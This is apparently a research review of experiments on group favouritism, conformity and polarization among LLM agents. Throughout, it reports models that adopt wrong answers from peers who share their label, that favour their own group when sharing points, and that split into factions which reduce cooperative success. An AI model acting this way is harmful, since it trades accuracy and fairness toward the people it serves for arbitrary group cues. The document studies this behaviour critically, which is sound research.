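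With ten agents in each group, random links give an assortativity score of about −0.05, because an agent cannot be linked to itself. The negative scores therefore don't show a preference for the other group. Lee found roughly the same score when the labels were hidden. Relative to this baseline, all six models moved towards clustering, though OLMo moved by only 0.01.

### Salience, hints and scarcity

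Lee takes the contrast between hidden and visible labels as support for self-categorization theory, in which a category affects behaviour only when it is salient, or prominent. But when the labels were hidden, agents saw their own group and never their partner's, so they couldn't tell which partners to favour. The zero result is a useful check that the simulation doesn't create bias by itself, but it provides little evidence about salience. The theory makes a more demanding claim, that even people who know everybody's group will act as group members only in some situations.

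Another of Lee's conditions comes closer to testing this. The prompt still gave the labels of the agent and its current partner but left labels out of the list of trust scores, which cut the number of labels per turn from 21 to 2. All six models still showed a significant effect, though the bias fell to 80% of its original size in Mistral and 34% in Llama. Salience could explain the drop, since favouritism was stronger when the prompt mentioned the groups more often. However, the original prompt also showed each label beside a trust score, so an agent could see which group it had come to trust more.

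Lee also tested whether the agents were simply treating the labels as a hint, using a second set of 360 simulations. The new prompt stated that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition between the groups mattered. If the agents were obeying a hint, spelling it out should have strengthened the effect, but the effect shrank in four of the six models. Lee concludes that obedience cannot be the main explanation. This is too strong, because three of those four models responded to the new prompt by complimenting their partners on 98–99% of turns, which left little room to treat the groups differently. In the original prompt, the label was one of very few facts the agents had about their partner, so they may still have taken it as a hint.

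The models' stated reasons suggest where some of the favouritism came from. When Lee had agents record a one-sentence reason for each action, between 7% and 31% of the reasons mentioned a group label, depending on the model. One Qwen3 agent explained a neutral response by writing "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction". The prompt contained nothing about rivalry. Social identity theory requires members to see the out-group as a relevant rival, and the model supplied that condition itself, presumably from what it had learned about groups in human writing. A model playing a typical group member would do the same. The reasons are also weak evidence about causes, as is any explanation a model gives of its own choices.

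Realistic conflict theory predicts that scarcity will make favouritism worse. When cooperation was limited in Lee's simulations, trust bias fell in every model, slightly in some and substantially in others, and only Falcon's network became more clustered. But this was a poor test of the theory because each agent had its own allowance, which no other agent could take, so the groups had nothing to compete for. The limit also restricted one of the main ways agents such as Qwen3's had favoured their own group.

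Lee's experiment therefore connects categorization to favouritism but doesn't test the rest of the chain. It did not measure identification, and it couldn't detect a motive for positive distinctiveness because agents never had to choose between a larger benefit for their own group and a larger lead over the other. Complimenting a Kappa took nothing from the Tilons. It also required no sacrifice from the agent, and Chen found that label effects shrink when choices require one.

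### Whether stronger identification means more favouritism

To test whether group labels affect choices through identification with the group, researchers need to measure how strongly each participant identifies. André Gagnon and Richard Bourhis did this in a minimal group experiment with people, published in 1996, and found that participants who identified more strongly with their group discriminated more. Liu and colleagues reconstructed this experiment and 11 others for HumanStudy-Bench, a platform that runs agents through published studies using the original materials and statistical tests.

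They tested ten models with four kinds of specification. The first gave the model only the task. The second also told it that it was a human participant, the third added an age, gender and education, and the fourth added a life story. One of the platform's scores, which runs from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the agents' data and the human data support the same conclusion. The models averaged 0.464 on this score across the four social psychology studies.

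That average cannot show whether agents reproduced the link between identification and discrimination, because it combines the minimal group experiment with studies of how people judge side effects, form impressions of personality and misjudge other students' attitudes to drinking. An agent could do well on those other studies and fail on the minimal group experiment. It could also favour its own group overall even if that favouritism were unrelated to identification.

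The benchmark's wider results give some reason to expect that second outcome. Liu and colleagues checked whether the effects that were strongest in people were also strongest in agents. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1, and no agent scored above 0.31. The agents tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. So if a group of agents shows favouritism, we still know little about whether the relationships around it will also appear.

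The link between attachment to a group and favouring it is harder to test in agents than in people. People differ in how much they care about a new group, so the experimenter only has to measure the difference, but repeated runs of one model may differ very little. A researcher can create variety with personas, but then the result may depend on how they are written. In HumanStudy-Bench, adding a life story to the demographic details brought Qwen3 Next closer to the human results and took Grok 4.1 Fast further from them, by similar amounts. The order of questions also matters, because an agent that first writes that it feels strongly attached to its group may then favour the group just to be consistent, if that answer stays in its context.

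### Whose answers agents accept

Self-categorization theory predicts that agents will trust their own group's answers more than an out-group's, whether or not they want their group to come out ahead. Soffer and colleagues tested this with 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, ranging from judging the length of lines described in text to logical deduction. Each model first answered alone, then saw seven peers all give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that answer.

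In the version closest to a minimal group experiment, one sentence in the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, and a label showed whether each peer was Blue or Green. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the prompt didn't mention groups, 16.4% when the peers were Blue, and 4.2% when the peers were Green. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results.

The models seem to discount outsiders much as people do, but they give little extra weight to their own group. In the human experiment by Abrams and colleagues, an out-group majority cut the rate of conformity by about three-quarters, compared with two-thirds in the models. An in-group majority raised it by about 80% in people. In the models, the increase was less than a quarter and only just statistically significant. Part of either change in the models could come simply from mentioning groups in the prompt. The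 comparison between 16.4% and 4.2% avoids this problem because only the peers' labels differ.

The effect also appeared when the out-group was another family of models, but not clearly when the out-group was human. Telling the models that their peers were safety-aligned changed how much they conformed overall, but group membership still influenced them.

Soffer and colleagues then added an eighth peer, an ally who gave the correct answer. In 1951, Solomon Asch found that one such ally reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5% when nobody mentioned groups. The table gives the models' rates, averaged over the colour groups, the model families and the division between AI and humans.

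| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An ally from the opposite group made the models side more firmly with their own group, even when that meant moving away from the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues regard this as irrational and unlike human behaviour, but self-categorization theory can explain part of it. If every Blue peer gives one answer and the only Green peer gives another, the disagreement follows the group boundary. The meta-contrast ratio is then high, the categories fit the situation, and members should rely on their group more. The same reasoning implies that a Blue dissenter among Blue peers should weaken the group's influence, and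 that did not happen. A simpler explanation is that labels are more useful for choosing between answers when the peers' labels differ.

Group membership mattered much less when the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering. Conformity without groups fell to 6.7%, and the average effects of in-group and out-group majorities were no longer significant. A small difference remained for the colour groups, where conformity was 8.0% with a Blue majority and 4.8% with a Green one. These results fit better with the idea that models use group membership as a substitute for evidence than with the idea that they put group loyalty ahead of the truth, because a model that has worked out the answer has less reason to rely on other agents' answers.

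### Similar peers are not the same as group members

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, defined groups by similarity instead of assigning them. They gave an agent a persona and generated others ranging from almost identical to completely unrelated. The agent answered a question alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of one similar and one dissimilar peer. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on several sets of questions and analysed cases in which the agent's first answer was right.

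When both peers gave wrong answers, agents were more likely to adopt the answer of the peer more similar to them. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, GPT-4o's gap was 4.3 percentage points when the two peers differed little in similarity to the agent, and 20.8 points when they differed most. Qwen3-8B's gap grew from zero to 35.5 points. Hiding the peers' personas removed most of the effect.

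The preference also led the agents to miss correct answers. When the peers differed most in similarity, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 52.8% if both peers were wrong, 58.0% if only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87.0% if only the similar peer was right.

These large effects may have little to do with groups, since nobody told the agents that they belonged to one. Billig and Tajfel's coin toss ruled out favouritism based on similarity, but this design leaves it possible. Similarity can also be a sign of expertise. In the sample prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking and from an artist who prefers intuition. On many questions the engineer would have good reason to trust the data scientist. If an agent playing an artist also preferred another artist's answer to a question about engineering, that would be better evidence of favouritism,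 but averages over many personas can't show whether this happens.

Role-play could also explain the gradual increase with similarity that Lei and colleagues found. An agent told to be a software engineer may take the data scientist's answer as a clue to what its own character would say, regardless of whether the answer is true.

The design of the main test probably enlarged the gap as well. The two peers always disagreed, and apart from their answers, the agent could see only their personas, so an agent that switched to one peer's answer had little else to base its choice on. When a single peer gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted it 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% if the peer was dissimilar. For Qwen3-8B the difference was only 2.9 points. Like the results with allies, this suggests that identity matters most when peers with different opinions also have different identities.

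Lei and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed more favouritism in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects. They suggest that agents fall back on identity when a question is hard, which may be right and is consistent with what Soffer and colleagues found about reasoning. But the correlation could also arise because a model that knows a subject well rarely adopts any peer's wrong answer, so the gap between in-group and out-group peers has to be small. A simple instruction to judge answers only by their correctness reduced the bias more than two elaborate reasoning procedures did. Since such a simple instruction was effective, the bias may have depended on the instruction to play the character.

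Earlier work with personas is even harder to interpret. Wenchao Dong and colleagues reported in 2024 that models given a social identity expressed prejudice against out-groups. A model given a real identity can draw on what it has read about how people with that identity regard others, so it could express this prejudice even if group membership itself had no effect. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because experiments with arbitrary labels avoid this problem.

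### Factions in groups with a shared goal

In the experiments on accepting answers, a single model responded to peers whose answers the researchers had written. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let all the agents respond to each other. They built groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In one game the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other they voted to remove members one at a time until only a few remained. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two peers of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained from supporting its own family.

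The researchers recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote it had just received from a peer. They used this to find clusters of agents that tended to agree, then measured how well the clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Without labels, the clusters scored between 0.02 and 0.08 against the true model families. When agents could see each other's families, the scores rose to 0.24–0.53 in the election and 0.55–0.76 in the removal game.

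Models from the same family might agree because their reasoning or writing is similar, so the researchers also shuffled the labels. The clusters then matched the false labels much more closely than the true families. Colour names had the same effect. In the removal game with 12 agents and shuffled colours, the clusters matched the colours with scores of 0.72 and 0.75, and the true families with scores of about zero. This is good evidence that the label itself splits the group, even when it has no reputation attached.

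The split made the groups worse at the cooperative tasks. On average, labelled groups took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, measured in tokens. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The researchers recommend hiding model identities from the agents but not from whoever runs the system.

One could explain the factions without social identity. Someone choosing a leader from among a dozen strangers, knowing nothing about their merits, may reasonably start with whatever distinguishes them. Del Giudice and colleagues designed the games so that no choice was better than another, which left the label as an obvious basis for coordination. They partly addressed this possibility by having groups answer difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with the elected leader's answer counting as the group's. Agents could then judge candidates by their answers, yet with true labels the clusters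 still matched the families at 0.28–0.40. These groups also answered correctly less often than unlabelled ones.

The models also assigned a higher probability to a possible vote when a peer with the agent's own label had cast it, and with shuffled labels this preference followed the false label. So agents were more ready to adopt the votes of their apparent group, as self-categorization theory predicts. But they could do this by following a simple rule, such as voting with those who share their label, without representing what is typical of the group.

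In social identity theory, members also want their group to compare well with others, which these games don't test. The split was sharper in the removal game, where one family could in principle end up as the only survivors. That might reflect rivalry, but the two games also differ in their voting rules and length. A direct test would keep one game and change only whether the families have something to compare, for example by announcing that the group will be told which family gave the best advice. If the agents want their own family to compare well, the split should become sharper. If they only use the label to decide whose vote to follow, the announcement should make little difference.

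## Whether favouritism comes from group identity or from copying observed behaviour

An agent in a simulated society may favour its own group because the prompt shows who shares its label, or because its record shows that agents with that label have been treating one another well. Chen built societies from which an experimenter could remove either kind of information, and concluded that the record matters more. On this view, the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have not acquired an identity. Chen's study is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication yet.

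### Separating the label from the history

Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. The program recorded each division in the logs of the agents involved, along with each agent's group. An agent might read that A7 of the Blue team had given it four points and A2 six. After ten rounds, a log held about thirty such events.

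Every agent then made a series of decisions about how to share points between two candidates, each in a separate call to the model with no memory of the others. The decisions came in matched pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the prompt included the log, whether it showed labels, or whether the candidates were familiar. Chen ran the experiment on 15 OpenAI models and repeated six of the main tests on three Claude models. The total is about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls, but agents with a shared history aren't independent, so each comparison is based on only four to eight societies.

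Favouritism, F, is the number of points that the in-group candidate gets minus the number that the out-group candidate gets. An 8–2 split scores 6. Two differences between conditions then separate the label from the history:

Cue effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

History effect = F(label and history) − F(label, no history)

The decision came in two versions. In the free version, the agent had to give away all ten points and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent could also keep points for itself.

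With neither a label nor a history, an agent can't tell which candidate is on its side, so F should be about zero. When giving was free, showing GPT-4.1 mini the label raised F by 6.23 points, which is roughly an 8–2 split. Adding the history raised F by only another 0.42, to about 6.65. When giving was costly, the label alone raised F by 1.84 points, and adding the history raised it by another 3.77, to about 5.61. The total was therefore about 1 point lower when giving was costly, while the label's share of it fell from 94% to 33%.

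| Model | Cue effect, free | History effect, free | Cue effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
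| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of the other OpenAI models behaved like GPT-4.1 mini. Among the 12 with a large cue effect when giving was free, the median cue effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. When giving had a cost, the history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models, and it grew as agents played more rounds. It was near its maximum after two rounds for Terra but still growing after ten for GPT-4.1.

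### What the cost changes

Part of this contrast comes from how Chen measured favouritism. In the free version, agents given only the label often gave 80–100% of the points to the in-group, so adding a history could not raise that share much further. Chen acknowledges this ceiling. The costly version has a similar problem, because agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. An agent that gives less away will show a smaller gap between two recipients even if its preference between them is just as strong.

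In a smaller test of the prompt's wording, agents with the option to keep points kept about four, and the cue effect was about 2.6. A gap of that size means the other six points were split roughly 4.3 to 1.7, so the in-group candidate got about 70% of what the agent gave away, although Chen describes the split as almost even. History also made most models more generous, which by itself would widen the gap.

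Points that a Blue agent keeps stay in the Blue team, so the option to keep points doesn't fully separate the agent's interest from its group's. An agent that only wanted Blue to finish ahead of Gold could keep everything and have a favouritism score of zero. The fall in the cue effect is therefore weak evidence about whether agents want their group to do better than the other.

This is better evidence that agents treat the free version's prompt as a hint. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing either way cut the proportion of 10–0 splits from more than half to 25%, although this didn't change the task. Adding the option to keep points cut the proportion to zero. The factions that Del Giudice and colleagues found also appeared in games where agents had nothing of their own to lose.

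Chen also states, incorrectly, that every earlier minimal group study of language models let the model give without losing anything itself. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, used dictator games, in which one player decides what both players get. In one game, the model could take 400 points and leave the other player 200, or take 200 and leave the other 600. The prompt put the two players in the same group or in different groups based on a colour drawn from an envelope, taste in paintings, home town or school.

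GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the GPT and Llama models tested, gave more weight to the combined payoff and less to their own when the other player was in their group. Most of the other six models showed little or no effect. The published averages combine arbitrary groups with groups based on home town or school, so they don't isolate the effect of a meaningless label. But they show that group membership could influence whether older models gave up some of their own payoff, before the players had any shared history.

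It isn't clear what a cost means to a language model. Leng and Yuan told models that 100 points were worth anything from one cent to $10,000, and the models' choices barely changed. Chen found about the same favouritism per ten points whether agents divided 4 coins or 100. The models seem to respond to whether they can keep something rather than how much they would lose. So the costly version makes the decision less like a request to pick a side, but it doesn't give agents a real stake.

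The history effect also depends on wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's costly history effect went from 3.77 to −0.10, so the result in the worked example above doesn't hold when the prompt's style changes. On the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above two points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those models. The significance stars in the preprint's table are unreliable here. The 0.42 for GPT-4.1 mini has three stars, but the 95% confidence interval given in the text, −0.86 to 1.69, includes zero.

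### Giving partners new names

When Chen hid the labels but left the history in the prompt, many agents still favoured their own group. The agents could still see handles such as A7, and their logs recorded which group A7 belonged to, so they may have been recognizing individuals rather than showing a lasting bias that no longer needed a label. To test this, Chen gave the two candidates new handles and left the logs unchanged.

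When labels were hidden and handles changed, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When labels were visible, changing the handles made no difference in 11 models and a difference of at most 1.4 points in the rest. Chen presents this as a correction to Lee, but Lee found no bias when labels were hidden. Lee's remark about what audits miss was about audits that only count types of action.

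The result with hidden labels can't rule out attachment to the group, because an agent that doesn't know which candidate is on its side can't favour its group even if it is attached to it. The same is true of Lee's simulations with hidden labels. The control shows only that recognition explains the favouritism that remained when labels were hidden.

When labels were visible, agents treated someone with an unfamiliar handle much as they treated a known partner with the same label. They did the same with real newcomers, who had joined after the last round and had no record. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect towards these strangers was 3.49 points, almost as large as towards agents it had played with. So the agents had learned something about the groups, not just about particular partners. Categories matter to people partly for the same reason, because people apply what they learn about a group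 to members they have never met.

### Rewriting the history

The experiment that tests the cause most directly replaced the live rounds with invented ones. Chen wrote logs in which each group favoured itself (a polarized norm), everyone split points evenly (an egalitarian norm), or the agent's own group favoured the other group (a counter-norm). Another log had a polarized norm, but the in-group candidate had given the agent no more than two points out of ten each time, while the out-group candidate had given it at least eight.

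Two more logs each contained only part of the polarized history, one with the agent's own past choices and the other with everybody else's. All the tests used the costly version and hid the labels, but agents could still identify the candidates from their handles. The table shows favouritism in points, and a negative number means the out-group candidate got more.

| Model | Polarized | Counter-norm | Egalitarian | Others' choices only | Own choices only | Individuals against the norm |
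|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | −5.04 | 1.15 | 4.21 | 5.07 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −6.44 | 0.76 | 5.84 | 5.36 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −9.01 | 0.24 | 8.43 | 6.33 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −6.72 | 0.02 | 4.96 | 0.23 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −5.44 | 0.85 | 6.52 | 5.23 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −5.91 | 0.03 | 3.63 | 1.61 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −3.23 | 0.00 | 0.65 | −0.28 | −4.02 |

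All 18 models favoured the out-group when their own group had done so. This rules out recall of the minimal group experiment as an explanation of the history effect because, as Chen points out, an agent reciting that experiment's result would not give more to the out-group because its teammates had. A fixed tendency to favour one's own group doesn't explain the effect either, unless it is weak enough for ten rounds of contrary behaviour to reverse it.

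When an individual's record contradicted the group norm, 11 of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, and the four smallest sided with the stingy teammate. Chen attributes this difference to ability, with weaker models failing to keep track of individuals. Showing the labels in this test moved some mid-sized models back towards the group. GPT-4.1's favouritism rose from −1.62 to 0.5, so the label still had some influence despite a clear record of each candidate's behaviour.

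The results from partial logs give mixed support to the claim that agents copy their group. GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own side by 5.07 points after seeing only its own past choices, more than it did after seeing only other agents' choices. It can't have learned a group norm from a log of only its own choices, so it may have been keeping its behaviour consistent, or just continuing the pattern in the text. GPT-6 Astra is a much clearer case of following others, because their record had a large effect on it and its own had almost none.

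### Models that don't take sides

GPT-6 Astra showed no favouritism in the live societies. It split the points evenly in 590 of its 592 replies, but when shown a scripted polarized history, it favoured its own side by 5.61 points. Chen calls the model a pure conformist. Its societies stayed even because every agent started with an even split, so the agents saw only even splits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

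These two models show how much depends on the first round. In the other models' societies, the agents created the polarized norm themselves, starting when they had a label but no behaviour to copy. So conformity can explain why favouritism lasts and grows stronger, but not why the first agents took sides. The label seems to have prompted that, either because it worked as a hint or because the model had learned from human writing that teammates favour each other.

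Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't fit the conformity account well. It copied its group's generosity to outsiders and repaid a generous outsider, but it hardly favoured its own side even when everyone else did. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favour its own group, which seems reasonable, but it means that "agents do what they have watched their group do" isn't true of every model.

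### Betrayal, disgrace and a free change of group

Chen then tested the account in situations it hadn't been designed to explain. After ten live rounds, agents received scripted continuations of their own logs. In one, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group, and on every model the balance shifted toward the other group. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents also gave much less to in-group members who hadn't targeted them. Most kept the points instead of giving them to the other group.

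In the next round, either nothing happened, the two offenders apologized, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. For 14 of 15 models, favouritism towards their own group was highest after a reprimand. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points if nothing had happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing.

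Chen sees the reprimand as a signal of the group's norm, which a conformist agent would follow. But the test then measured how the agent treated the same members who had issued the reprimand. Those members had gone along with the abuse before taking the agent's side. An agent that rewards people for how they treat it would become more generous to them for that reason alone, and an apology from two other members would have less effect.

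When an in-group member was caught cheating, all 15 OpenAI models reported less pride in the group, and on 14 of them nearly every agent gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. The cheater's share fell to zero on 14 models, but favouritism towards the rest of the group changed by less than a point on 14 models. Chen's explanation is that one member's act doesn't change what the group as a whole has been seen to do.

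Another result shows that this explanation is partly after the fact. Chen had expected agents to treat the whole group better if a member won a prize and shared it, since sharing adds to the group's visible generosity. Sharing made no real difference except in the two smallest models. Chen then concluded that agents infer norms from repeated behaviour and reputations from single acts. That may be right, but it needs a separate test in which several members share prizes.

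The last situation involved three groups with very different public wealth. The poorest members had 0 to 10 points each and the richest had 100 to 110. Any agent could join another group for free, which would change its membership but not its own wealth. Agents on eight of the 15 models never accepted, and only 0–8% of the poor ones moved to a richer group. They gave reciprocity as their reason, and one explained that "members have consistently reciprocated my support". When the richest other group invited them, nearly all agents on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini left, but agents on the models with the strongest history effects stayed.

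Agents that changed groups in the scripted continuations soon began to favour their new label. On 14 of 15 models, they gave more to a stranger from the new group than to one from the old group. Terra's gap was 9.8 points, even though most Terra agents still said they preferred their old group. Agents that were only continuing their earlier pattern of giving would have kept favouring their old group. These agents seem instead to have applied a rule such as "members favour their own group" to whichever group they were now in, which requires keeping track of their own membership. However, they may also have learned what to expect from their new group in the rounds after the move.

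### Whether conformity is an alternative to identity

Chen concludes that favouritism in these societies is "conformity to observed group norms rather than an acquired identity". The evidence for conformity is good, at least for the stronger models other than Opus. But the contrast with identity counts against only one of the two theories, because self-categorization theory predicts that a Blue agent would favour Gold because the Blue group does.

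These experiments fit social identity theory less well than they fit copying. The theory predicts that agents will resist the counter-norm, but they gave the other side points that they could have kept or given to a teammate, and the task did not reward generosity with status. Agents also split points evenly under an egalitarian norm, which is hard to explain if they want their side to be ahead.

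The experiment with wealth also counts against the motive. The theory requires an attribute worth comparing, and wealth is an obvious one, so making it public should have increased favouritism. On GPT-4.1 mini, favouritism was 4.0 points when the prompt showed everyone's wealth and 6.7 when it didn't. Under the theory, members of a low-ranking group should also move to a higher-ranking one when they're allowed to and can't improve their own group's standing. Almost none did. Attacks from the other group had no consistent effect, raising favouritism by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and lowering it by 2.0 on GPT-5.1.

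The payments for disavowal and display suggest group identity instead. Some agents gave up a point to distance themselves from a cheat, and when a member of their group won a tournament, the proportion of Astra agents that paid to show the group badge rose from 0% to 79%. Someone who cared how others saw the group might do both. But the prompt offered "disavow" and "display the badge" as named options just after a scandal or a victory, so a model could easily be following a familiar story. Disavowal also varied a lot between models, with all Haiku agents paying to disavow the cheat, compared with 12% of Sonnet agents and no Opus agents.

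Expected reciprocity is harder to rule out. An agent's log mostly records how others divided points between it and somebody else, so teammates who follow a polarized norm are generous to the agent, and teammates who follow the counter-norm are stingy to it. If the scripted logs keep this format, an agent that repays good treatment would favour its own group under the polarized norm and the other group under the counter-norm, just as an agent that follows its group's norm would.

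The results with strangers don't settle the matter, because an agent may help one Blue member expecting another to return the favour. The test that set individuals against the norm doesn't settle it either. Chen attributes the result to reputation, but the record concerned how each candidate had treated the agent itself, so repaying them is ordinary reciprocity. Leng and Yuan found that seven of their eight models helped a player more often if that player had helped them, and also if the player had helped a third party, so models could respond to past generosity without any groups being involved.

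Most models still favoured their own group by several points when the log contained only the agent's own choices and no one had given it anything. This is the best evidence that reciprocity doesn't fully explain the favouritism. Reciprocity fits Astra better, because seeing its own past choices made almost no difference to its behaviour.

### The missing comparison

None of these histories shows whether agents follow their own group in particular. In the polarized history, Blue favours Blue and Gold favours Gold, so a Blue agent that favours Blue could be following Blue's norm or the norm both groups share, which is to favour one's own group. Chen describes the counter-norm only by what the agent's own group did. Researchers would have to vary each group's behaviour independently to separate these explanations. The table shows which side a Blue agent should favour under each one.

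| What the history shows | Follows Blue's norm | Repays generosity to Blue | Copies the commoner rule (favour your own, or favour the others) | Copies whichever label got more points | Wants Blue ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue favours Blue, Gold favours Gold | Blue | Blue | Blue | Neither | Blue |
| Blue favours Gold, Gold favours Blue | Gold | Gold | Gold | Neither | Blue |
| Both favour Blue | Blue | Neither | Neither | Blue | Blue |
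| Both favour Gold | Gold | Neither | Neither | Gold | Blue |

Only an agent that follows its own group's norm would favour Blue, Gold, Blue and Gold in that order. An experiment by Soffer and colleagues gives some reason to expect this pattern. Models accepted the same wrong answer about four times as often from arbitrary teammates as from outsiders, so who did something can matter as well as what they did. But accepting an answer is a judgement about what is true, and agents may respond differently to a habit of sharing points.

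The table can't separate repaying generosity from copying the more common rule, since both predict the same choices. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that different social processes can lead a society of agents to similar behaviour, and that researchers who want to identify a norm should also measure expectations. In these societies, that would mean asking agents in separate calls what they expect each candidate to give them and what they think their group would approve of. What agents expect to receive should predict their choices if they are repaying favours or hoping for them, while what they think the group approves of should predict their choices if they are following a norm.

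Researchers could also tell agents that the two candidates will never allocate points again and that nobody else will learn of the decision. Chen's test decisions were one-off, but the agents may not have known that nobody could repay them. When Yamagishi and his colleagues removed the prospect of repayment in experiments with people, favouritism disappeared. If it disappears in agents too, they were probably favouring their group because they expected favours in return. If they still follow Blue's norm and ignore Gold's when they have nothing to gain, self-categorization theory will have passed a test that is missing from the existing experiments.

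## Whether discussion makes groups of agents more extreme

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves a whole group further in the direction it already leaned, which is different from an agent copying the position its group already holds. Researchers need to know whether group polarization happens in agents before they can ask what causes it. Most of the relevant experiments report that agents either came to agree or split into camps, but neither result shows whether the group as a whole became more extreme.

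### Measuring the shift

Suppose opinions run from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support), with 0 as neutral. The measure is the change in the group's average, counted as positive if the group moved further in the direction it already leaned:

Signed shift = sign(average before) × (average after − average before)

If five agents start at 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 and finish at 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, their average rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the signed shift is +0.6. A group that went from −1.0 to −1.6 would get the same score. Many studies of agents instead measure the average distance from neutral, regardless of which side each agent is on. The table compares the two measures for several kinds of change.

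| What happens | Before | After | Signed shift | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | +0.6 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| Convergence on the majority | −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Divergence | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | −2, −2, 0, 2, 2 | None, because the group had no lean | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Drift to a default near +2, from a supportive start | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | +0.6 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
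| Drift to the same default, from an opposed start | 0, −1, −1, −1, −2 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | −2.6 | 1.0 → 1.6 |

Distance from neutral increases under both group polarization and divergence, so it can't separate the two. The signed shift can, because it measures movement in the direction of the group's initial lean. But it also increases when a single dissenter is converted, and it can't separate polarization from drift toward the model's default opinion if the group started on that side. It is also undefined for groups with no initial lean, and many simulations start with agents spread evenly around neutral.

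### Discussions that end in agreement

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents debate the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts are replaced. They chose it because it has no accepted answer that a model could default to. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). At each step, one agent tried to persuade another, which could accept, reject or ignore the argument and move its opinion by one point.

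In one scenario, 20 agents started at each of the seven opinions, so the average was neutral. With both models tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, disagreement soon disappeared. The agents ended up agreeing with the statement they debated, whether it was that the ship is the same or that the ship is different. This suggests that they were drawn to whatever statement the prompt contained, so their shift away from neutral may not mean that discussion made them more extreme.

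In another scenario, most agents started out strongly opposed to the statement, but Cau and colleagues report that consensus around it emerged in almost every setting. A group that moves from opposition to agreement has a negative signed shift, the opposite of group polarization.

The two models differed in which opinions their agents accepted. Mistral agents were more likely to accept an opinion the more it agreed with the statement, regardless of their own opinion. Llama agents accepted most opinions at high rates, and agents that already agreed with the statement always accepted strong disagreement with it. This makes it harder to explain why Llama populations also ended up agreeing with the statement.

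The preprint described the agents as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with others. A later journal article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), rejected that description and argued that persuasion was asymmetric, because agents more readily accepted opinions closer to the statement. That explanation fits the Mistral results better than the Llama ones. In either case, the direction of the shift came from the wording of the question, not from where the group leaned.

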